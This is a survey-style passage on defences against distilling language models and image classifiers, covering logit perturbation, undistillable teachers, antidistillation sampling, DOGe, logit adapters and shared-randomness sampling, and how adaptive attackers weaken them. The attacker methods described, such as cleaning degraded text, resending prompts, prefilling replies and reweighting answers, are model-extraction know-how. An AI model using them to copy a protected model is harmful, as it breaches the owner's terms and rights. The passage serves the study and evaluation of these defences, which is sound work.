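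The theorem's quantity also differs from the conditional mutual information that Ye and colleagues reduced in image classifiers. They measured how much a single label drawn from the probabilities reveals, and in the example with two cats, a temperature of 20 reduced that almost to zero. But dividing logits by 20 also multiplies them by an invertible matrix, so it wouldn't change the theorem's quantity.

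The rest of the training loss has no firmer link to information, because Fang and colleagues can't compute how much the logits reveal about the text and use the angle between the gradients instead. They concede that they have no rigorous proof connecting that angle to the information revealed.

The students' results also suggest misdirection. Fang and colleagues note that if the logits carried nothing beyond the correct token, distillation would amount to ordinary training on the reference answers. Removing information should therefore lower a student's score only to its baseline. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended almost eight points below its baseline under AlphaNet, so it must have learned something harmful from the altered probabilities. In one example, a student of that size correctly calculated the price of three kinds of pastry, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 794 instead of 694, then repeated the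 answer without stopping.

As with image classifiers, an attacker can test the student on a few held-out problems to see whether it has been misled, or look for better settings. Fang and colleagues chose the learning rates that worked best with the unprotected teacher and kept them when they added the matrix, so their attacker never retuned them against the defence. They did vary $\alpha$ in one test, and the defence still worked.

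No one has tested an attacker who tries to undo the matrix. If $A$ and $B$ leaked, he could apply the inverse directly to the logits, though if he had only probabilities, one constant per list would remain unknown. Otherwise he would need examples of the same logits before and after the change. He might have these if he had saved answers from before the owner introduced the defence, because the underlying teacher stays the same and he could repeat his old queries. The logits of a model like Qwen2.5-7B are all combinations of the few thousand numbers that enter its last layer, so a few thousand token positions would in principle be enough to work out the matrix's effect. A hundred worked solutions contain more positions than that. He would need the full list of logits at each position, which the students in these experiments had.

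### Training a teacher to be hard to copy

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, change the teacher's weights instead, as nasty teachers do. They first asked why distillation between language models sometimes fails when no one is trying to prevent it. One reason they give is that common tokens such as "the" keep small probabilities even where they make no sense. Over the whole vocabulary, these add up to a large part of the KL term, so the student is trained partly to match noise.

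A teacher's probabilities can also favour wrong answers. Zhan and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model answer graduate-level questions several times and compared the distillation loss on its right and wrong answers. A wrong answer got the lower loss for 59.7% of the questions with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 65.6% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

They then tried to strengthen or weaken these effects deliberately. The teacher writes several answers to each question, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with high rewards more likely. The training maximises

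$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{task}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_C)\right]$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards good answers, $\pi_\theta$ is the teacher in training, $\pi_T$ is the original teacher and $\pi_C$ is a small model that acts as a proxy student. The $\beta$ term keeps the new teacher close to the old one. If $\eta$ is negative, the teacher learns to write answers that the small model would also find likely, and becomes easier to distil. If $\eta$ is positive, it learns to write correct answers that the small model finds unlikely, and becomes harder to distil.

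In practice, the reward for an answer $s$ is $\log\pi_\theta(s)-\log\pi_C(s)$. Each model computes its own probability for the whole text, so the teacher and proxy can have different tokenisers.

Zhan and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1 or −1 and trained two teachers, Gemma-3-12B (an open Google model) and Qwen3-8B. The students were Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows percent accuracy on moderately hard math problems from BigMath and on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The students of the original teachers were trained by on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token.

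| | Gemma: BigMath | Gemma: CSQA | Gemma: MMLU-Pro | Qwen: BigMath | Qwen: CSQA | Qwen: MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 63.9 | 78.6 | 52.8 | 62.5 | 83.7 | 65.5 |
| Undistillable teacher | 64.9 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 |
| Student before distillation | 41.3 | 68.9 | 34.4 | 52.6 | 74.4 | 29.7 |
| Student of original teacher | 49.5 | 70.5 | 39.2 | 50.2 | 74.0 | 45.7 |
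| Student of undistillable teacher | 16.5 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 21.5 | 26.3 | 12.3 |
| Student of distillable teacher | 52.3 | 71.0 | 40.0 | 61.5 | 79.2 | 54.6 |

These effects are far larger than the matrix's. The undistillable teachers became more accurate than the originals because the training also rewards correct answers. The distillable versions were slightly more accurate still, so resisting distillation made the gain a little smaller. Making the Qwen teacher undistillable took about 142 hours on an H100 graphics processor, less than the 197 hours for one run of on-policy distillation.

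The harm also spread to other subjects. When Zhan and colleagues trained the Gemma teacher only on mathematics and then distilled it on CSQA, the student scored 2.4%. CSQA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and the much lower result suggests that the student often gave no usable answer. In one published sample, a Qwen3-1.7B student calculates the right answer to a problem about selling eggs, then keeps checking it without finishing. Other samples repeat a phrase or a formatting mark. This damage is severe, but an attacker would notice it at once and could go back to the version of the student from before distillation.

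In a further test, Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K fell from 88.9% to 11.8% after it learned from an undistillable version of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But an attacker would have had little reason to copy this teacher, because the original DeepSeek model scored only 79.9% on GSM8K, and Qwen3-4B also outperformed it on the other three benchmarks before this training.

It's unclear why the students collapse. Zhan and colleagues say undistillable teachers consistently amplify the problems they identified earlier. Their measurements support this for Gemma, but less clearly for Qwen. The average divergence per token between the Qwen student and teacher barely changed, going from 0.208 to 0.207 on the easier BigMath problems and from 0.362 to 0.365 on MMLU-Pro. The teacher's preference for wrong answers rose on three of the four benchmarks but fell slightly on MMLU-Pro, where the student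 also collapsed.

The published answers suggest a simpler explanation. After solving the egg problem, the undistillable Gemma teacher added the Swahili word for eggs, the chemical symbol for gold and the Fibonacci sequence. The Qwen teacher's reasoning included a plan to add "extra numbers that don't affect the final answer but confuse the model". This reads as if someone had told the model to insert distractions, although the published evaluation prompts contain no such instruction. A Llama teacher switched between English and French, deducted an invented tax and got the answer wrong.

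Customers would see these detours too. Zhan and colleagues measured the teachers' usefulness by final answers and, for open-ended requests, by an automatic scoring model, so their results don't show whether people would accept such text. They also didn't test whether an attacker could recognise the distractions and remove them. And they didn't report how well a student performs when it learns only from the undistillable teacher's written answers, the kind of distillation that a service without logprobs still allows.

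## Can altered token probabilities protect a model that returns only text?

Changing the teacher's logits affects even a student that sees only text, because the teacher uses them to draw each token. Suppose the owner swaps the probabilities of "coffee" and "tea" after "She stirred her", so that "tea" gets 0.5 and "coffee" 0.3. The attacker still receives one word, but it is now more likely to be "tea". As with the sampled lists of Anshumann and colleagues, the noise averages out over many draws, so training on the text moves the student towards the altered probabilities.

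However, the customer reads the same text as the attacker. If a text service always picks its most likely token, a perturbation that preserves the top answer doesn't change the text at all. A defence for text therefore has to change the hard labels, so the floor for image defences no longer limits it. The answers can still be correct, because a long solution can reach the same result in many ways. The owner looks for solutions that reach the correct result but are poor training data.

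### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses the teacher's output one token at a time. Among tokens that are plausible under the teacher's distribution, it favours those that would worsen a student trained on them.

To predict that effect, the owner uses a proxy student with weights $\theta$ and a loss $\ell(\theta)$, which measures how badly the proxy does on the task the owner wants to protect. This could be its cross-entropy on a large collection of worked solutions. If the proxy trains for one step of size $\eta$ on a token $x$ that follows the text $c$, its weights become

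$$\theta^+=\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p(x\mid c;\theta)$$

and its loss on the task changes by

$$\Delta(x)=\ell(\theta^+)-\ell(\theta)$$

A positive $\Delta(x)$ means learning this token made the proxy worse. Computing it directly would take one gradient and one full evaluation of $\ell$ for every candidate token. With Qwen2.5's vocabulary, that would be about 150,000 of each to generate a single token.

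Savani and colleagues avoid this in two steps. For a small $\eta$, the change in loss is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta(x)}{\eta}\approx\big\langle g,\ \nabla_\theta\log p(x\mid c;\theta)\big\rangle,\qquad g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$$

The vector $g$ doesn't depend on the token, so the owner computes it once and stores it. The other gradient still differs for every token. But the inner product is also the rate at which $\log p(x\mid c)$ changes when the weights move in the direction $g$. The owner can estimate that rate by moving the weights a little each way:

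$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p(x\mid c;\theta+\epsilon g)-\log p(x\mid c;\theta-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

The estimate needs only two slightly shifted copies of the proxy. Each copy gives log probabilities for the whole vocabulary in one forward pass, so two passes give the estimate for every token. Since $g$ points towards higher loss, the first copy is slightly worse at the task than the proxy and the second is slightly better. The estimate is high for tokens to which the worse copy assigns a higher probability than the better copy does.

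The teacher then draws its next token from

$$p'(x)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x\mid c)}{\tau}+\lambda\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's own distribution, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Savani and colleagues call the added term a penalty, although it makes harmful tokens more likely. At $\lambda=0$ the teacher samples as usual.

The next table applies the formula to "She stirred her" at temperature 1, with invented estimates and treating all other words as one.

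| | Coffee | Tea | Soup | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Estimated harm, $\hat\Delta$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Probability at $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Probability at $\lambda=1$ | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

A reader could hardly notice the difference at the lowest setting. At the highest, "soup" is four times as likely as before. A word like "gravel", with a probability of perhaps one in a billion, doesn't appear in the text at any of the three settings unless its estimate is enormous. But a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens probably contains a few with very large estimates, and a high $\lambda$ can make them appear.

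The shift $\epsilon$ must also be large enough that rounding errors don't obscure the difference between the two copies, but small enough that the approximation holds. Savani and colleagues chose 0.01 after comparing the estimates with exact derivatives on one proxy.

### What the teacher gives up

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The proxy has to share the teacher's vocabulary because the owner adds the correction token by token. The student can come from a different family, as it did here. The results were broadly similar when the teacher and student both came from the Qwen family or both from Llama.

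On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the unprotected teacher scored about 90% and its student about 65%. A setting that lowered the teacher's score by one percentage point lowered the student's to about 56%. One of the researchers gave figures for a stronger setting in a talk with the same title as the paper, *Antidistillation Sampling* (Kolter, 2025). With the teacher at 80%, the student fell from 62% to about 45%. The student fell below its accuracy before distillation only when the teacher dropped to 70%.

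Raising the temperature also makes text worse as training material, so Savani and colleagues used it for comparison. It harmed the student far less for the same drop in the teacher's accuracy. The teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did worse than it would have with no distillation. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's score by four points left the student at about 52%, while antidistillation sampling brought the student as low as 40% for the same drop in the teacher's score. Libon and colleagues summarize the GSM8K results as roughly a 40% loss for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher.

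An attacker who has worked solutions can train on them, so the student's accuracy before distillation is a low baseline. Fang and colleagues trained the same Llama student on the reference answers alone, and it reached 46.85% on GSM8K. Compared with that score, the one-point setting leaves the attacker with a gain of about nine points, and the owner has to give up about ten points of their own model's accuracy to remove it. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained and graded their models differently.

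Accuracy also understates the harm to customers. Savani and colleagues let a model write its reasoning, prompted it for a final answer and graded only that answer. A sample at about 82% teacher accuracy reads normally until it calls a girl saving for a wallet "Stingy Betty". Another, at about 71%, starts with scattered words such as "fiber" and "Aldo", apologises that its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call one another), and then correctly works out a painter's sales. At 28%, much of the text is nonsense about rodents and alcohol, mixed with Chinese characters. Kolter called the method "not a practical approach yet by any means" and expected attackers could get around it with filters.

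The defense requires two extra passes through the proxy for every token. Running a 3-billion-parameter proxy twice beside a 7-billion-parameter teacher nearly doubles the computation, if computation is proportional to the number of parameters. The proportional increase would be smaller for a much larger teacher, provided a small proxy still predicted the effect on students well enough.

Savani and colleagues argue that their method is also harder to reverse than a fixed change to the logits, because the correction varies from token to token and depends on a hidden proxy. But the same preceding text always produces the same correction. The main reason an attacker can't subtract it is that a text-only service doesn't return the altered logits.

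### Why near-certain classifiers need a different version

The formula works on any list of probabilities, so an owner could also use it to protect an image classifier. But a confident classifier gives the wrong classes little probability, which leaves the correction little to adjust. *ADS-C* (2026) measured the total probability that well-trained classifiers give to the wrong classes. The median was $8\times10^{-7}$ for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Earlier measurements on the same two designs gave much higher medians, 0.09 and 0.20, and it's unclear why they differ so much. Either way, a language model spreads its probability over many more plausible options, so the correction has more to adjust.

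Adding 2 to a wrong class's logit makes that class about seven times as likely relative to the right one, which changes almost nothing if the class started at one in a million. A larger correction doesn't solve the problem, because pictures differ greatly in how far the top logit leads the second:

| Lead of the top logit | Lowest tenth of pictures, at most | Median picture | Highest tenth, at least |
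|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 |

On CIFAR-100, a correction that closed the gap on the median image could easily change the model's top answer on images it is unsure about, while its output on images it classifies confidently would still look almost unchanged.

Unmodified antidistillation sampling lowered students' accuracy by less than two points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Confidence-based temperature scaling addresses this by choosing a temperature for each image. If the top probability exceeds a threshold, the service flattens the probabilities in proportion to the excess; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. This gives the wrong classes enough probability for the antidistillation correction to have an effect. The service then applies the correction only to the wrong classes' logits and randomly shuffles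 those classes' probabilities for every query.

The full combination lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-20 student by about 18 points on CIFAR-100 and 27 points on CIFAR-10. These drops are 41% and 34% of the original accuracy, which implies that without the defense the students reached only about 44% and 79%. A similar small network in Ma and colleagues' experiments reached 92% on CIFAR-10 from labels alone, so the students here were weak even without the defense. Using the correction and the shuffling without the flattening gave about 63% of the full combination's protection and 74% of its loss in teacher accuracy.

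This defence lets the top answer change so that an attacker can't rely on hard labels, but the shuffling weakens that protection. If an attacker sends the same picture several times, a different wrong class gets the high score each time, while the teacher's original top class keeps its score. Averaging the lists would reveal that class, but not how the teacher ranked the wrong classes, because they all get the same average. Customers also lose the confidence scores where the teacher was most confident.

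### DOGe: retraining only the last layer

An owner of a language model can avoid the extra passes by building the distortion into the weights. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain only the teacher's last layer, which turns its internal features into logits, and freeze everything below it. For each token of a training text, they minimise a loss equivalent to

$$L=\mathrm{XE}(p',y)-\lambda\,m\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r_i)$$

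where $p'$ is the teacher's distribution, $y$ is the correct token, and $p$ and $r_i$ are the softened distributions of the teacher and of the *i*-th of $N$ fixed proxy students. The mask $m$ is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and 0 for tokens in the final answer. (Li and colleagues print a plus sign before the second term, but they describe the divergence as something to maximise.)

DOGe's loss has the same form as the nasty teacher's, but it pushes the model's outputs away from those of models that stand in for its imitators, instead of those of an ordinary network that usually shares its architecture. Training only the last layer also fits Ma and colleagues' finding that most of the change in image classifiers seemed to occur in that layer.

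The effect on customers is different. A nasty classifier can hide its false peaks below a correct top answer, but a language model that samples will sometimes write the token at a false peak, and the customer will read it. The mask confines the deliberate distortion to the reasoning, but the same layer also produces the final answer, so the cross-entropy term has to keep the answers correct. The mask also means that the defence protects much less when an attacker never receives the original reasoning. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4.

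In one comparison with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-1B as the student, Li and colleagues found that the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved across several benchmarks while the student's fell sharply. They describe the altered reasoning as hard to follow, which also makes it harder to check.

DOGe's theoretical guarantee adds little to the experiments. The theorem states that the training will seriously harm students, but it assumes that moving away from the proxies produces text that unseen students also find hard to learn, which is most of what it needs to prove. This assumption isn't obviously true, because a good teacher also differs most from a weak student where the student has most to learn. DOGe's divergence measures only how much the teacher differs from the proxies, whereas antidistillation sampling estimates whether a token would harm the proxy's performance.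 DOGe's proxies never train on the defended text during this process.

DOGe adds no computation when the model answers, and a developer could install the altered layer before releasing a model's weights. But anyone who downloaded the weights could retrain that layer.

### An adapter with a strength setting

In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce both garbled text and extra computation. When they tested antidistillation sampling, the teacher sometimes switched language in the middle of an English problem or wrote meaningless fragments before a correct answer. The method makes the text hard to learn from by making it bad, which they call "anti-distillation hacking," and a test that checks only final answers doesn't detect it.

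Their defence leaves the whole teacher frozen and adds a small network, the adapter, that reads the teacher's last internal features $h$ and computes a correction $A(h)$ to the logits. After training, the service uses

$$z'=z+\delta A(h)$$

where $z$ is the original list of logits and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At 0 the owner gets the original teacher back exactly, so he can adjust the defence without retraining. The service needs no proxy at this stage.

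During training, Dao and colleagues shift the proxy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at predicting the teacher's text, then train the adapter to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the shifted proxy. They compare only the tokens that the shifted proxy ranks highest, which excludes very unlikely ones. Positions where the shifted proxy's predictions are uncertain count for more, because several continuations are plausible there.

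The adapter's loss moves the teacher towards a worsened proxy, whereas DOGe moves it away from ordinary ones. Antidistillation sampling also favours tokens that a worsened proxy scores highly, but it subtracts an improved copy's scores, so whatever the two copies share cancels out. The adapter's loss doesn't subtract anything. If the shift is small, the adapter may mostly learn to write text that a small model would be likely to produce. Zhan and colleagues trained teachers in roughly that direction to make them *easier* to distil, so the theory behind the adapter's loss is less convincing than the theory behind antidistillation sampling.

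Two further terms protect the customer. One keeps the teacher's most likely tokens close to their original probabilities. The other keeps the output compatible with the tokens predicted by one of the teacher's middle layers, which Dao and colleagues expect to favour fluent but less specialised continuations. In their tests, removing this second term made the text less fluent.

The "conflict-aware" part decides how strongly to push when the two aims disagree. Let $u$ be the gradient that protects customers and $a$ the gradient that hinders students. Apart from a tiny constant that avoids division by zero, each step uses

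$$u+\lambda a,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \kappa-\frac{\langle u,a\rangle}{\|a\|^2}\right)$$

The fraction measures how much of $a$ the customer's gradient already contains. With $\kappa=0.5$ and a fraction of 0.7, the two aims largely agree and $\lambda$ is 0. With a fraction of −0.3, protecting customers would undo part of the defence, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.8 and the combined step contains $-0.3+0.8=0.5$ of $a$. The combined step never contains less than $\kappa$ of $a$, so every step pushes against imitation, though only as the proxy measures it.

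Dao and colleagues report that, on reasoning benchmarks, the adapter substantially reduced what student models learned while the teacher's accuracy and fluency stayed close to the original, but the adapter still changes the text every customer reads.

### Lossless for one account

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) control the random numbers that the service uses to draw tokens, and leave the token probabilities unchanged. Their method is therefore not a perturbation defence, although it addresses the same objection about harm to customers.

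Suppose the service picks the word after "She stirred her" with a random number between 0 and 1. Numbers below 0.5 give "coffee", those from 0.5 to 0.8 give "tea" and those from 0.8 to 0.9 give "soup". Normally every request gets a fresh number. If 100 accounts send the sentence once each, about 50 get "coffee" and 30 get "tea", and someone who controls all the accounts can estimate the teacher's probabilities. With the lossless method, all 100 accounts get the same number. If it is 0.6, they all get "tea", and 99 of the answers add no information.

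The service groups queries by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. It derives the random numbers from the group, the count and a secret key, so one account's third question about fractions uses the same random numbers as any other account's third question about fractions.

Diao and colleagues define "lossless" to mean that every answer an account receives follows the teacher's original distribution for that query, and that the account's successive answers are independent of one another. Both properties hold for each account taken alone, including an attacker's, as long as the numbers derived from the secret key behave like truly random ones. Answers to different accounts are no longer independent, so two honest users who ask the same question may get the same answer word for word, though most people would not mind.

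The method therefore works only against a distiller who spreads similar queries over several accounts. Diao and colleagues measure the harm by the gap between a student's loss on its training examples and its loss on new ones. In their simplest case, which leaves out queries altogether, an attacker has $K$ accounts and makes $T$ requests from each. Under standard assumptions, the bound on this gap is proportional to

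$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}\ \text{ with ordinary sampling},\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\ \text{ with shared random numbers}$$

With 100 accounts and 1,000 requests from each, the attacker collects 100,000 answers but only 1,000 different ones, and the bound is ten times as large. Adding accounts no longer helps, so he has to send more requests from each account, which takes longer or makes the account easier to detect.

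Real queries differ, so the loss of information is usually smaller. Two algebra problems have different solutions even when the service uses the same random numbers for both, and the student can learn something from each. In that case, by Diao and colleagues' theorem, the harm depends on how large the range of queries for the task is. An attacker could also try sending each kind of question from only one account, which would keep his answers independent but limit how many he could collect on each subject.

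For language models, Diao and colleagues used a Qwen3.5 teacher with 397 billion parameters and three students with 7 or 8 billion, and tested the students on mathematics and programming. They also distilled image generators, with the queries spread over 50 accounts. In both settings, the students did worse with the defense than without it. A distiller using a single account would have received training data of the same quality as without the defense, and they rely on the provider's monitoring to deal with that case.

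## How well do the language-model defences hold against attackers who adapt?

Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher favour words that would worsen a student's training. Savani and colleagues tested it against an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the responses. Libon and colleagues point out that the tests of DOGe and of Fang and colleagues' matrix assumed a similarly passive attacker. In 2026, three groups tested antidistillation sampling against attackers with more freedom. A fourth group tried to copy a model protected by a retrained last layer, as in DOGe.

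### What may the attacker do?

Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by his query budget *Q* (calls to the teacher), his data budget *D* (different prompts) and the interface profile *P*. Earlier tests usually gave one number for both budgets. Separating them matters because writing a good prompt takes a lot of work, while sending it again takes only another call. If *Q* is larger than *D*, the attacker can resend prompts that got poor answers. If *Q* is smaller, he has to choose which prompts to send.

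The interface profile *P* covers three stages of a call:

- what the attacker can send besides the prompt, such as a temperature or the opening words of the reply,
- what the provider does to the answer before releasing it, such as filtering, shortening or summarising it,
- what comes back, which may be text alone or text with token probabilities.

A defence can succeed against one combination of *Q*, *D* and *P* and fail against another, so a reported drop in student accuracy means little unless the researchers state all three.

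Libon and colleagues used the same DeepSeek teacher, Qwen proxy, Llama student and training recipe as Savani and colleagues. The attacker had 5,231 prompts from GSM8K. Libon and colleagues focused on five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still answered at least 70% of the problems correctly, compared with about 90% without the defence.

### Cleaning the text

The weakest attacker in these tests, like the one in the original experiments, gets one query per prompt and sees only text. He differs only in deleting repeated passages before training, which requires no extra queries. Antidistillation sampling produces many such passages. In one published sample, the teacher correctly calculates that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then writes "Palest" and line after line of "xD". Deleting the repetition leaves a correct solution followed by one stray word.

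Removing the repetition raised the student's accuracy well above the originally reported figures. At the stronger of the five settings, a passive attacker's student had ended up less accurate than before distillation, so the answers looked worthless as training data. Once the repetition was removed, distillation improved the student at every setting. The original result therefore depended partly on the attacker not inspecting the data.

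Of the other cleaning methods that Libon and colleagues compared, the best deleted repetition and used a second language model, GPT-4o mini, to pick out noisy words to remove. With this method, the student lost about as much accuracy as the teacher did, instead of about twice as much. Discarding every text with a wrong final answer helped only a little. Removing words to which the student assigned low probability made the result worse, perhaps because some of those words were the ones it most needed to learn.

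### Asking again

An attacker can also resend a prompt when the answer is wrong. With only 5,231 queries this hardly helped, because each retry took a query away from a new prompt. Retrying helped much more with a larger query budget. At the defence's three weakest settings, having twice as many queries as prompts brought the student's accuracy nearly back to its level when the owner only raises the teacher's temperature. Raising the temperature affects students very little in this range, so the defence had almost no effect left.

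Libon and colleagues propose a matched-utility budget, which sets the number of queries a test allows the attacker according to how much the defence inconveniences customers. If a defended teacher often gets things wrong, an honest user who needs a correct answer has to ask again. The attacker uses the same service, so a test should let him ask at least as often as that user must. The budget is *D* multiplied by the average number of tries an honest user needs for each prompt.

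Suppose the defended teacher gets easy questions right nine times in ten and hard ones half the time, with equal numbers of each, so its accuracy is 70%. An honest user needs about 1.1 tries to get a correct answer to an easy question and 2 for a hard one, or 1.56 on average. An attacker with 5,231 prompts who is allowed the same average gets about 8,100 queries. If the owner strengthens the defence, honest users need more tries, so the attacker's budget grows too.

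At the stronger settings, students with this budget recovered nearly all the accuracy they had lost. Libon and colleagues estimated this by interpolating between the budgets they tested. Their estimate of the budget is also somewhat low, because it leaves out questions that the teacher got wrong 16 times in a row. These made up less than a tenth of the questions at these settings.

The argument assumes that both the honest user and the attacker can recognise a wrong answer. The attacker can do so here because GSM8K comes with solutions. A programmer can often run the code to check it, but someone asking for medical advice usually can't tell that he should ask again. For questions like that, the honest user retries less, so the matched budget would be smaller, and he suffers more from the defence.

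### Controlling the first word

In another test, Libon and colleagues made one change to the interface, letting the attacker choose the first word of each reply. Setting a single ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points at every query budget. At the higher budgets, students nearly matched those distilled from the temperature-raised teacher at all five strengths.

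One word makes such a difference because antidistillation sampling works best where the teacher is unsure. A small correction is enough to put "tea" ahead of "coffee" when their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.5, but not when "coffee" has 0.95. Libon and colleagues measured the teacher's uncertainty at each position and found that a fixed opening made it more certain about the words that followed. The defence then changed fewer of the teacher's first choices, and more of the solutions were correct.

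A provider can close this route by not letting users write the start of a reply. DeepSeek's interface lets them do so, as Anthropic's did until the company removed the option with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Removing the option also takes a useful feature from honest customers, such as those who need replies to start in a fixed format.

### The distillation game

The attacker in *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) has fewer options. He only decides how much weight each answer gets in the student's training. He sends no extra queries, has no control over the reply and doesn't edit the text.

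Allouah and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which the teacher moves first. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value to the student of training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The teacher chooses a distribution of answers $\pi$ to release, and the student then chooses a weighted version of it, $\sigma$, to train on:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\sigma}\,[v(x,y)]$$

Two limits keep the game realistic. The released distribution, $\pi$, must stay close to the undefended teacher's, $\pi_0$, so that customers still get good answers. The average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ therefore may not exceed $\varepsilon$. The student's distribution, $\sigma$, must stay close to $\pi$ because the student can only select from what it received, so the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,\pi)$ may not exceed $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, the student is passive.

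If one side's choice is fixed, the other side's best reply has a simple form:

$$\sigma^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

The student gives exponentially more weight to valuable answers, and the teacher makes them exponentially rarer. The constants $\eta$ and $\lambda$ depend on how much each side is allowed to change.

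To use this rule, the student needs a way of measuring value. Allouah and colleagues take

$$v(x,y)=-\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big\rangle$$

where $\theta$ are the student's weights and $\ell$ is its loss on a set of examples that the attacker has kept back. The value is positive if learning the answer would lower that loss. Apart from the minus sign, this is the same quantity that antidistillation sampling estimates for each token to find harmful ones. The owner has to estimate it on a proxy before the text goes out. The attacker can compute it afterwards on his real student and update it as training proceeds.

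Suppose three answers have values of 2, 0 and −2, and $\eta$ is 0.5, the setting used in the experiments. A passive student would give each a weight of one third. The adaptive student gives them 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In practice, the answers with low weights include a solution that starts sensibly and then repeats the word "raiding" until it ends.

The models were the same as in the tests by Libon and colleagues. The next table gives accuracies in percent, with settings chosen so that the two defences reduce the teacher's performance by similar amounts. Product-of-experts is a new defence that Allouah and colleagues derived from the game. The last column gives the time the teacher took to write its answers, as a multiple of the undefended teacher's time.

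| | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | | | | |
| No defence | 87.2 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34.3 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Product-of-experts | 81.6 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 1.6 |
| **MATH** | | | | |
| No defence | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| Product-of-experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3 |

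Against antidistillation sampling, the adaptive student scored about 50% higher than the passive one on both sets of problems, a gain of 17 percentage points on GSM8K and 4.5 on MATH. Against product-of-experts, the relative gains were 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. The MATH figures are less certain, since the passive student's score with product-of-experts has a standard error of almost three points. Reweighting did not help students of the undefended teacher, so the gains come from undoing the defence rather than from better training in general.

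In a separate run on GSM8K, discarding obviously bad answers helped the attacker less than adapting did. Allouah and colleagues removed every answer that contained an unexpected script or one token repeated many times in a row. This raised the passive student's accuracy by only 2.6 points with antidistillation sampling and 5.5 with product-of-experts. The adaptive student, which trained on all the answers, scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher, respectively, than the student trained on the filtered answers.

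That seems to conflict with the large gain that Libon and colleagues got from deleting repetition. But they removed the bad passages and kept the rest of each answer, while this filter discarded whole answers and left shorter flaws in the others. Together, the results suggest that many damaged answers still contain a good solution.

### A cheaper defence

Product-of-experts uses a simpler measure of value: how much more likely the teacher finds an answer than a proxy student does. An answer that the teacher finds likely and the proxy doesn't may contain something the student has yet to learn. Putting this measure into the teacher's best reply gives

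$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{1-\gamma}\,p_S(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

where $p_S$ is the proxy's distribution and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The service applies the formula to one token at a time, because it can't calculate it for every possible complete answer.

Suppose the teacher continues "She stirred her" with "coffee" at probability 0.5, "tea" at 0.3, "soup" at 0.1 and everything else at 0.1, while the proxy gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. With $\gamma=0.65$, the setting in the GSM8K table, "coffee" drops to 0.29 and "tea" rises to 0.50. A word to which either model gives a very low probability stays unlikely, so the text should remain readable.

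The product-of-experts defence needs one pass through the proxy for each token, and antidistillation sampling needs two, which explains most of the difference in time. Product-of-experts also damaged the text less. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how easily a reader could check each solution, on a scale from 1 to 5, and product-of-experts got more high ratings than antidistillation sampling on both problem sets. Claude's ratings agreed fairly well with a person's, but the comparison covered only 30 solutions.

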